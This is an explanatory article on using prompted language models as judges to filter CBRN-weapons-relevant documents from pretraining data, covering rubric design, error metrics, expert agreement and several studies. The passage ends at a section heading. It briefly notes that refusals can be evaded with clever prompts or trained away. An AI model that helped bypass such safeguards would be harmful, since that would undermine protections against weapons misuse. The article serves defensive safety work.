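# Using prompted language models to judge whether documents contain weapons-relevant content

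## What is a prompted hazard judge, and what is it for?

A prompted hazard judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a document and uses written criteria in its prompt to judge whether the document contains knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model is not trained specifically for this task. The criteria are called a rubric, though some developers call them a policy or a constitution. One important use of these judges is filtering the training data of other language models.

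A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small research model on about 410 million web documents, then on a smaller, more scientific mixture. Some of the text in any such collection is relevant to weapons, and a model picks up that knowledge along with everything else.

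A developer can leave hazardous text in the training data and train the finished model to refuse dangerous questions. But users get around refusals with clever prompts, and anyone who holds a copy of the model can train the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods for making a model resist such tampering fail within several hundred steps of further training. Pretraining data filtering instead removes the hazardous documents before training. After 10,000 steps of training on biology papers close to the hazardous kind, their filtered models still had noticeably less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they found no damage to unrelated abilities. However, when the prompt contained the missing information, the filtered models used it nearly as well as the unfiltered one did.

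According to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most frontier laboratories filter their training data for safety in some basic form. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The public evidence on judges therefore comes from rather few studies.

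### Three ways to find the documents

Keyword lists require the least computation. O'Brien and colleagues compiled 6,178 scientific terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, a search that runs easily on ordinary processors. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, which is unsurprising because it includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". It is also hard to decide how strict a keyword filter should be. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports that keyword filtering of CORD-19, a public collection of coronavirus papers, removed 0.46% of the records at the mildest of three levels, 20.87% at the middle level and 70.40% at the strictest.

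A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that a developer fits to labelled examples so that it can give new text a hazard score. O'Brien and colleagues fitted one (ModernBERT-Large, a compact model for reading and sorting text) to about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to review the documents that the keyword list flagged. A classifier can use context that a word list misses, but it needs labelled examples and learns any flaws in their labels.

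The prompted judge replaces the labels with instructions. It works "zero-shot", meaning that the model does the task from the rubric alone, with no labelled examples in its training or its prompt. This is useful because labels for hazardous text are scarce, and experts who can supply them are expensive. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had no labelled documents and generated artificial ones to test their filters. Labels are still needed to check whether a judge works. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, adjusted their judge's prompt until it did well on a labelled validation set.

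Prompted judges are also attractive because a developer can change the criteria by editing text. The criteria in American biosecurity policy, for example, changed recently. For more than a decade the official category for worrying biology was dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, defines it as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* superseded the 2024 version of the DURC policy, according to ASPR's page on the new policy. The replacement has two main categories. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" covers work on a biological agent that could bring about any of seven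 listed outcomes and do significant harm to society. "International research of concern" depends largely on where the work takes place and who oversees it.

A developer whose rubric cites DURC can rewrite the paragraph in an afternoon, while one with a trained classifier has to relabel examples and train again. Even with a rewritten rubric, a judge that sees only the document cannot apply the second category reliably, because a paper's text often doesn't make clear whether a foreign laboratory had adequate oversight. Both categories are also meant to decide which research the government will fund, not which texts a model should read.

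Some critics also worry about how easily a judge's prompt can be edited. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that keyword lists are suited to removing specific facts or events, whereas model-based filters can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints, and that better language models are making model-based filters available to more people. Someone could make a prompted weapons judge flag documents about a political movement instead by replacing its rubric.

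### Why the decision is hard

Most science that bears on weapons is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate research but could also serve harm. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a document would help someone build a weapon than whether it mentions one, and the answers often differ.

A news report about a chemical attack may name the agent in every paragraph, and so be flagged by any keyword list, without making its readers better able to repeat the attack. A laboratory protocol can contain pages of materials and steps that would help someone with bad intentions, yet never mention weapons. Textbook chapters are harder to judge because they teach principles that thousands of students need and that a weapons programme would need too. Whether to flag one depends on how specialised the detail is and how much general competence the developer is willing to remove from the model along with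 the hazard.

A long, otherwise harmless review article may also contain two paragraphs that a developer would want to remove. With one verdict per document, the developer must either keep those paragraphs or lose the rest of the article. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by classifying individual tokens (words or fragments of words). They tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that removing tokens cut medical ability as much as removing documents did, while reducing biology ability less.

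### WMDP and the use of proxy knowledge

Researchers who study filtering need an agreed example of hazardous knowledge, and many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. The questions cover biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, but not the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

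Li and colleagues sort knowledge into levels. The bottom level is general science, which a model should keep, and the top level is actual instructions for weapons. WMDP tests the level between them, which is expert knowledge that is a precursor to, neighbour of or component of the top level. They chose this level because a public collection of weapons instructions would itself help attackers. For the same reason, domain experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two further experts examined each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

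Li and colleagues tested whether their public questions were a good stand-in for more sensitive ones by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after a procedure designed to erase the hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models, and the private questions came out of the same writing process as the public ones. Li and colleagues also note that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could combine what it knows to do so.

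The multiple-choice format also gives clues to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, and that three language models all answered about 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question.

For judging documents, the papers that accompany the WMDP test matter more than its questions. There are 24,453 hazardous biology papers and 66,360 harmless general biology papers, and O'Brien and colleagues treat this sorting as expert labels. The harmless set was built partly by keyword exclusion, so its labels are somewhat rougher than "expert" suggests. More importantly, the boundary between the two sets is a matter of judgment. Li and colleagues classed research on viral vectors, on which much gene therapy depends, as hazardous because they thought wide public access to it would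 do little good and might do harm. A gene therapist could reasonably disagree. O'Brien and colleagues say they adopt WMDP's boundary rather than try to draw their own, but a developer writing a rubric for real use has to decide where the boundary goes.

### The judge's three jobs

The most established use of a prompted judge is labelling a sample of documents. O'Brien and colleagues had expert labels only for scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge on the web might also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They therefore used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to judge about 75,000 web documents that their keyword list had flagged, and added its verdicts to the data for training and testing their classifier. Their counts add up to roughly 8,500 documents, or 11%, that the judge marked as containing proxy knowledge. EleutherAI, the research group that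 led the project, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the main filtering run used no large language model.

A judge can also check another filter's decisions. A filter that needs less compute reads every document, and the judge reads only the flagged ones to find harmless documents that should be kept. Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter, with a trained classifier first and a prompted judge second.

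The remaining job is direct filtering, in which the judge reads every document and its verdict decides whether the document stays. Chen and colleagues ruled this out for a whole pretraining collection because their judge cost too much to run, but it is practical on small collections. Rathi and Radford did the same job with medical content, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to remove non-medical documents from their medical test set and medical documents from their other test sets.

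### Counting the mistakes

For all three jobs, it matters how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. As an invented example, suppose experts have labelled 100 documents and a judge then reads the same 100.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Experts call it harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of documents that are hazardous, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a judge that flagged nothing would agree with the experts on 90 documents, nearly as many as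 this judge's 94.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the judge is exactly as good as in the table but hazardous documents are 1% of the collection instead of 10%, then among 10,000 documents it catches 80 of the 100 hazardous ones and also flags about 440 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 15%. The 1% rate is based on *Deep Ignorance*, where a keyword list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents and the Llama judge confirmed about 11% of a sample of those, which together imply that a little under 1% of the collection is proxy biology. This figure is rough because it assumes that the sample was representative, the judge was right and the keyword list was nearly complete. Text at the level of actual weapons instructions must be much rarer.

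The keyword list shows how much the choice of test documents can affect these numbers. O'Brien and colleagues measured the list's recall at 98% and its precision at 58% on a test set built from WMDP. When they added web documents that the Llama judge had labelled, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

Many filters output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a document counts as hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues removed 2.02% of the documents in the more scientific mixture when they set the threshold on their trained classifier to 0.5, and 4.96% when they set it to 0.0105. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1, which weighs false positives and false negatives equally. They also show that a poor classifier can still filter effectively if its threshold is low enough and the model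 is trained on enough data.

Whether to weigh the mistakes equally is a judgement about costs. EleutherAI came away thinking that filtering too little is the commoner worry, since throwing out about a tenth of the training data barely moved most benchmarks. I'd put limited weight on that

 reassurance for the fields nearest the hazard: the biology benchmark in the study left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with WMDP, and those are the subjects where over-filtering would show first.

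A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. The wording of its rubric determines how strict it is, so a developer who wants higher recall has to rewrite the rubric or ask the model for a score instead.

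## How are written criteria turned into a verdict?

Each judge call includes the developer's prompt, which contains the rubric, and the document. Chat models usually accept a system message for standing instructions and a user message for the material to work on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to classify text by whatever policy the user supplies. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the policy in the system message and the document in the user message. Keeping them separate helps the model treat instructions in the document as material to judge instead of orders to follow.

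OpenAI recommends that a policy have an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't count, and a few short examples from near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally", which make the criteria ambiguous. Based on early testing, it suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, though its model can handle about 10,000. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a rubric of over 300 lines for harassment alone, in which each rule is meant to settle a boundary case that would otherwise depend on the reader's own assumptions. Developers have to test which approach suits their model.

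Long documents need their own rule. O'Brien and colleagues split texts that were too long for their trained classifier into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A developer can do the same with a prompted judge. This stops a hazardous passage from being overlooked because the document is long, but it also gives longer documents more chances to trigger a false alarm.

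The prompt ends with instructions for handling unclear cases and formatting the answer. An ordinary program then searches the model's reply for the verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that check text against supplied rules, reproduces the prompt of one such model, DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard-8B receives numbered rules and a transcript, and must end its reply with PASS or FAIL, after a few sentences of reasoning if the developer asks for them. Some developers enforce the format in software. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five language models as graders, each grader has to fill in a fixed data structure, and the program retries a failed call up to three times.

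Some replies may still contain no usable verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, left such cases out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but a filter still has to keep or remove the document. Keeping it risks a miss and removing it risks a false alarm, so the default for failed calls affects precision and recall, as the rubric does.

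### The *Deep Ignorance* prompt

O'Brien and colleagues published the prompt they gave to Llama 3.3 70B, with the criteria redacted. The prompt tells the model to assign a 1 to documents that contain proxy knowledge of biological threats and a 0 to the rest. The unredacted part is short, and nearly every line favors a 1.

A document that matches any single criterion gets a 1, and the prompt repeats this rule. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the judge wrongly finds each one in 2% of harmless documents. If those errors were independent, the judge would wrongly flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless documents. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but adding criteria still tends to reduce precision. The rule does improve recall, however. If a hazardous document meets two criteria and the judge spots each one 80% of the time, independently, the judge will miss the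 document 4% of the time.

Second, borderline texts get a 1. In the earlier invented example of 100 documents, the judge flagged 12 and passed 88, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 67%. Suppose six of the 88 were borderline and one of those six was hazardous. Flagging all six would raise recall to 90% and lower precision to 50%. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Losing five harmless documents to catch one hazardous one might be fine for a web collection with hundreds of millions of documents, but a greater loss for a small collection of biology papers.

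Third, the judge should lean towards 1 for technical text about COVID, probably because pandemic research shares methods and vocabulary with the proxy topics, while a language model may treat COVID as an everyday subject. The rule should raise recall on coronavirus research, but it should also cause the judge to flag some harmless COVID papers. It shouldn't affect ordinary news, but when O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents their filters removed, non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common false positive. One example was a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant. The rule may have contributed, since the judge's labels helped to train the classifier, but the keyword list must also have flagged these articles.

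The wording also loosens between the heading above the criteria, which covers documents that "contain" any of the listed items, and the closing instruction, which covers text "related to" the listed categories. A newspaper article about a laboratory accident could be related to a category without containing any of the knowledge in that category. A judge that follows the closing instruction would flag more documents, so the looser wording probably raises recall and lowers precision too.

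Finally, the judge must return only the label. The reply takes little compute to generate and is easy to parse, but the developer can't tell from a 1 which criterion the document met, or which line of the rubric to fix if an expert disagrees with the verdict.

### What the judge labelled

O'Brien and colleagues ran this prompt on about 75,000 web documents that their keyword list had flagged, and divided the results among their classifier's training, validation and test data.

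| Use of the judge's labels | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Validation | 1,026 | 6,639 | 7,665 |
| Test | 1,027 | 6,637 | 7,664 |
| Total | 8,538 | 66,327 | 74,865 |

The judge labelled only 8,538 (11.4%) of the 74,865 documents that the keyword list flagged as containing proxy knowledge, even with all the rules that favour a label of 1.

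The judge's labels influenced the classifier more through the harmless examples than through the hazardous ones. The judge supplied about 10% of the hazardous training examples but 41% of the harmless ones (53,051 of 130,667). Every hazardous document it missed therefore trained the classifier to treat similar documents as harmless. This is a good reason to count borderline texts as positive when a judge labels training data, because the classifier learns some of the judge's errors and will then pass similar documents across the whole collection.

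These labels can't show how many hazardous web documents the keyword list missed, because the judge only saw documents that the list had already flagged. The list's recall on this part of the test set is therefore 100% by construction. This explains why the list's recall stayed at 98% when O'Brien and colleagues added the judge's documents to the test. The list caught about 9,588 of the 9,782 hazardous documents in the original test set. Adding the judge's 1,027, all of which the list had flagged, gives 10,615 of 10,809, which matches the 98.21% they report. Measuring what the list misses on the web would require running the judge on documents that the list didn't flag.

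Rathi and Radford used a judge in a similar way for their medical filter. They trained a small document classifier on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and it reached an F1 of 0.94 on test documents labelled by the same judge. That score measures how closely the classifier matched the judge, so if the judge misread the criteria, the classifier would be marked correct for repeating its mistakes.

### Why a tuned prompt is not quite zero-shot

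O'Brien and colleagues used Llama as a zero-shot judge, in the sense that they did not train it on the task and the unredacted part of the prompt contains no labelled examples. But they adjusted the prompt until it performed well on their validation split. The expert-curated part of that split has 2,444 hazardous papers and 7,492 harmless texts, mostly general biology papers. When a developer compares two wordings on labelled documents and keeps the better one, some information from the labels gets into the prompt.

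This is far less information than a classifier gets from training on 198,184 documents, but it still inflates the validation score, because a developer who tries twenty wordings will keep one that happens to suit that sample. A fair estimate needs documents that were not used to choose the wording. The method also requires labels, which most developers considering a prompted judge lack.

Clarifying the rubric clauses that judges disagree about requires no labels, but it may not bring their verdicts closer to those of experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach on general rating tasks, not hazardous documents. They split rubrics into smaller criteria, ranked these by how much a panel of judges disagreed, and had a language model rewrite the most contested ones. The judges then agreed with each other more than they did after edits to arbitrary clauses.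 Their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two of the three datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance.

This result makes sense because clearer wording can help judges settle on one reading of a clause, but that reading may not be the one the experts intended. For a CBRN rubric, an expert still has to decide where general science ends, and labelled examples are often the easiest way to convey that decision. Chen and colleagues suspected that harm was too nuanced to specify through simple prompting, and that training on labelled examples let a model pick up distinctions that their written criteria had missed.

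Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt is a compromise, and OpenAI suggests four to six. The judge is then no longer zero-shot. In a CBRN rubric, realistic examples near the boundary may also be sensitive, which makes the prompt harder to share and check.

### Discussing a danger and giving instructions

Criteria have to describe what a reader could do with the text in order to separate discussion of a danger from usable instruction. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers is an example. It allows news reports without replicable detail, safety advice, and critical or educational discussion. It forbids instructions, preparation steps, advice on sourcing materials, tips for making the activity more effective, and narratives detailed enough to serve as a walkthrough. Without the rule on narratives, someone could get around the policy by presenting a procedure as fiction.

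The policy draws a clearer line by listing both allowed and forbidden content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier trained on examples generated from written constitutions, does the same for many kinds of harm, with a description of legitimate related uses for each harmful category. The constitutions also record whether a category needs a rule for figurative language. Violence needs one because people often talk about it figuratively, but CBRN doesn't.

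*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) draws a similar line for weapons, between actionable guidance and passive information. It uses word lists to measure this distinction in the answers that models give to people planning an attack. One list has words typical of instruction, such as "steps" and "procedure", and the other has scientific terms, such as units of measurement. A model fails this criterion if more than 70% of the attack plans made with its help contain at least one piece of interactive technical instruction from the model.

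This test would work poorly on scientific documents, because the methods section of almost any laboratory paper contains both kinds of words. More fundamentally, the distinction suits a chatbot's answers better than training data. It makes sense to ask whether an answer tells the user what to do, but a language model in training learns from explanations as well as instructions, and it can combine facts from many documents, none of which is a usable recipe. A filter that removed only step-by-step procedures would leave in the papers that explain why the procedures work.

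O'Brien and colleagues avoid this problem by targeting expert knowledge next to weapons knowledge, whether or not it is written as instructions, but they also remove a lot of legitimate virology. A rubric for training data could instead have the judge assess how specialised the technical detail is and whether it would help with a step that is difficult for a weapons programme. That would separate a news report from a protocol, and a textbook chapter from a specialist review, but the judge would need to know which steps are difficult. Some taxonomies add a "topical" class between safe and toxic, which lets the developer decide separately what to do with documents that discuss the subject without giving much help.

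### One question or one per criterion

A developer can ask for a single verdict on the whole rubric, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or for a verdict on each criterion. Separate verdicts show which criteria a document met, so the developer can find a badly written criterion and ignore it without running the judge again. *GIM* uses this approach, with rubric items that each test one thing and don't depend on the others. *propella-1* (2026), a tool for sorting pretraining documents, records 18 properties for each document, on the grounds that a single score discards information that developers need later. Developers can then combine the properties into whatever filter they want.

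A judge can give a separate verdict on each criterion in a single call, or assess each criterion in its own call. Separate calls are meant to avoid the halo effect, first documented by psychologists in human raters, in which a general impression of something influences the ratings of its individual qualities. A judge that finds a document alarming on one criterion might become more likely to decide that it meets the others.

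Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive language models on benchmarks of essays, dialogue and chatbot answers, using either a separate call for each criterion or a single call for all of them. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much for the DeepSeek model, although changes in how a third party routed the DeepSeek requests may have affected that last figure. Their main conclusions were the same either way, so there's little sign that separate calls are worth the money on tasks like these. The extra cost could be larger for pretraining documents, because each call processes the document again. The longest text that the models graded on a scale had 1,114 words, and scientific papers are usually several times that length.

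Separating the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear criteria into four rubrics may be more useful. OpenAI found that putting several policies in one prompt caused small but meaningful losses in accuracy. Four calls per document would be expensive for a large collection, but a keyword list could be used to select the rubrics each document needs.

### A label or a grade

A yes-or-no answer is the simplest to parse and to compare with an expert's. A grade lets the developer choose a threshold after seeing the results, and rank documents so that experts can read the most worrying first. Some developers ask for a safety score from 0 to 5, and *SafePyramid* includes a prompt for a category and a risk score from 0 to 100.

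Graded scales are difficult because each level needs a meaning. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models' answers to harmful requests for correctness and specificity on scales from 1 to 5, but described in detail only what a 1 and a 5 should indicate. This leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 up to the grader, and different models may interpret it differently.

Language models may also use scales differently from people. In one benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human raters put 36% of their ratings of learners' essays in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention, and results from grading essays may not carry over to weapons content. But if a hazard judge gave high grades as rarely, a developer who removed only documents graded 4 or 5 would miss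 most of the documents that experts would grade that high. Developers should therefore set the threshold using labelled documents rather than the descriptions of the levels.

A program can also get a score from a yes-or-no judge by reading the probability that the model assigns to "1" as the next word, just before it writes its label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking the model to state its confidence as a number, using QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on public tests of whether chatbot messages are safe. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of safe texts were wrongly flagged, the model caught 30.6% of the unsafe ones when scored by probability and 10.0% when scored by stated confidence. The model tends to state the same few numbers, which makes it hard to set a fine threshold.

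### Reasoning before or after the verdict

A developer can ask for the verdict immediately or let the model reason first. Language models write their output in order, so an explanation that comes after the label can't change it, though it may help a person who reviews the verdict. O'Brien and colleagues put the reasoning before each answer when they graded responses to harmful requests, but asked for no reasoning when they labelled documents. OpenAI suggests that its model decide and then justify briefly, but that model reasons in a separate channel before it writes its answer.

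Judges are usually more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points in models trained for the task. But when at most 1% of safe texts could be flagged, reasoning reduced the share of unsafe texts caught from 40.0% to 13.8% for a Llama model trained for safety classification, and from 30.6% to 16.8% for QwQ-32B, which had no training on the task.

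They attribute this to overconfidence. In one example, the model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe before it started reasoning, and 99% by the end. When wrong answers get scores as extreme as right ones, no threshold can separate them. Two remedies partly helped. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false positive rate. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning did at least about as well as the better of the two, though they reported this for a different task, checking whether answers matched their sources.

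Whether the judge should reason depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept. If 1% of documents are hazardous and the judge flags 1% of the harmless ones, a judge that doesn't reason catches 30.6% of the hazardous documents with a precision of about 24%, while one that reasons catches 16.8% with a precision of about 15%. Neither would be much use as the only filter, since both miss most of the hazardous documents. A developer willing to lose 5% or 10% of harmless text can set a much lower threshold, where the disadvantage of reasoning shrinks or disappears. If the judge returns only a label, without a score, reasoning's higher accuracy is a good argument for using it. Reasoning makes every reply longer, which is practical for 75,000 documents but not for 400 million.

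### General models and models trained to follow policies

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both used general models as judges. A large general model's extensive scientific knowledge should help it recognise what a technical paper would enable someone to do. But it was built to converse with users and may apply a rubric loosely or refuse to process the document.

A model trained to apply supplied policies should follow the written criteria more closely, but it can still flag harmless content. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each input and had an F1 of 0.85 on the basic queries, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones. A model trained by the benchmark's developers had an F1 of 0.97, although being built by the same team probably helped its score. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on thousands of examples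 will probably do better than its policy-following model on any particular task.

A newer kind of model reads a rubric and a text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. In most comparisons they were about as accurate as the inexpensive language models, or better, at a small fraction of the cost. They don't explain their verdicts, and they make similar mistakes to the language models. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A developer who checks one judge's labels with another should therefore be careful about treating agreement as confirmation, even when the two models work quite differently.

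## How often do judges agree with experts?

A judge can't consistently match experts on documents that the experts classify differently, so it matters how often experts agree with each other. On dual-use biology, they disagree fairly often. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) asked three scientists whether each of 22 virology papers met the US government's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Each scientist had at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology after graduate school. Most of the papers appeared to involve moving a harmful gene from one virus into a different species of virus. The scientists agreed that nine papers met the definition and six didn't, and they split 2–1 on the other seven.

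Across all papers and pairs of evaluators, two experts gave the same verdict 79% of the time. If we treat one expert's votes as the correct labels, another expert's votes have an F1 of about 0.82. A language model that scored 0.82 against one expert on similar papers would be doing about as well as another expert. A score of 0.95 would make me suspect that the test papers were easier, or that the developer had tuned the prompt to one person's habits.

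The 79% could be too high or too low as a guide to other documents. The most experienced evaluator wrote the first assessments, and the other two then recorded whether they agreed. People who read a senior colleague's opinion first tend to move towards it, so three independent readings would probably have produced more splits. But Godbold and colleagues used these papers to illustrate how hard the decision can be, and a random sample of documents would contain many more easy cases. One paper also appears twice in the published tallies, once as unanimous and once as a split.

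Some of the splits seem to come from gaps in the criteria. In one paper, researchers gave a virus a gene from a related virus, apparently expecting it to gain a harmful ability, but it didn't. The senior evaluator thought the expectation was enough to meet the definition, but the vote went 2–1 the other way. In another, researchers added genes from a virulent strain to a harmless one. The senior evaluator thought this didn't count because nobody would expect the result to be worse than the virulent strain, but it is unclear whether the result should be compared with the virulent strain or the harmless one. A rubric could settle each question in a sentence. A rubric for training data, though, would have to address what a reader could learn from the paper, whatever happened in the experiment.

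Agreement also depends on how much of a paper the reader sees. Godbold and colleagues collected 20,099 papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract, then used word lists and human review to narrow them to 145 that appeared dangerous. Of these, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers and 47 were studies of drug resistance. Only 15 of the remaining 39 experiments still seemed dangerous on closer inspection. A judge that reads only abstracts is likely to flag many papers that an expert would clear after reading further.

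### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters will agree on some documents by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many documents as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

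In the earlier invented example, experts called 10 of 100 documents hazardous, the judge flagged 12, and they agreed on 94. If their labels were independent, they would both flag 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of documents and both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, so pₑ is 80.4%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. A judge that flagged nothing would have a kappa of 0, because pₒ and pₑ would both be 90%.

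Now suppose that the same judge, with the same error rates, reads a collection in which only 1% of documents are hazardous.

| | 10% of documents hazardous | 1% of documents hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80.4% | 93.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

Raw agreement goes up slightly, while kappa falls by almost two-thirds, even though the judge is the same. Nearly all of its agreement with the experts now comes from harmless documents that almost any rater would pass. So 95% agreement on a typical web collection is weak evidence that the judge can recognize weapons-relevant documents. Because kappa depends on the base rate, developers also can't compare kappas from test sets with different base rates, or assume that a kappa from a balanced test set will hold on the web.

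For three or more raters, the usual equivalent is Fleiss' kappa, which is about 0.57 for the votes on the 22 virology papers. Hazards weren't rare in that set, since 58% of votes were "yes". Two evaluators voting "yes" at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

### The bioRxiv screen

A much larger study, *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), had no expert labels. The researchers collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts for names of dangerous agents, technical protocols and policy terms, drawn from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on weapons-related goods. The search kept 2,361 preprints (4.5%), and the researchers gave the 1,000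 most recent to a language model. The model therefore read about 2% of the 52,000 preprints the study describes as screened.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine were DURC outcomes, and three covered pathogens with pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues call the other five governance criteria, and these covered practical details that could make misuse easier. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team averaged the scores. They flagged a paper if its average reached 3 on any criterion.

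This flagged 232 papers (23.2%). Of these, 114 were flagged on at least one DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a governance criterion, with some overlap. About half of the flagged papers (118) were not flagged on any DURC criterion.

I suspect much of this comes from loose rules. A paper could reach a score of 3 on "contextual" evidence alone, where its methods implied a concern that the abstract never stated. One of the pandemic criteria covers any research involving a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, so an ordinary vaccine study could meet it. That may be reasonable for a policy survey, where a flag can simply prompt a closer look, but a data filter with the same rules would remove a lot of harmless medical research.

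Experts didn't check the flags in Sharma and colleagues' study. The researchers acknowledge that their method lacks large-scale human validation, and they plan to compare its scores with expert-annotated papers. They did test whether unrelated papers get low scores. The average score across all criteria was 0.02 for 500 random bioRxiv preprints that keyword filtering had excluded, and 0.001 for 500 random papers from a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Random scoring would average 2.5.

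This test is easy to pass. A judge that flagged every paper naming a dangerous pathogen would do well, because most of the control papers don't name any. The 500 rejected preprints are also too few to show how many hazardous papers the keywords missed. Even if none of them were hazardous, the true rate among rejected papers could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 300 of the 50,352 papers the keywords removed.

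Sharma and colleagues also measured how well the model agreed with itself across the three runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for graded scores. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. By their count, GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. Its two lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40, were for how to obtain agents and how to weaponise them, which are probably the details a data filter most needs to catch. Several criteria have different names in the reliability results and in the prompt, so it's unclear which rule some of the values belong to. Even a perfect alpha wouldn't show that the model was right, since it could make the same mistake in all three runs.

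The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also scored the keyword-selected papers. With the same rubric, its average concern score was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.16. Without expert labels, there's no way to tell which model's scores were more accurate.

### Web pages with human labels

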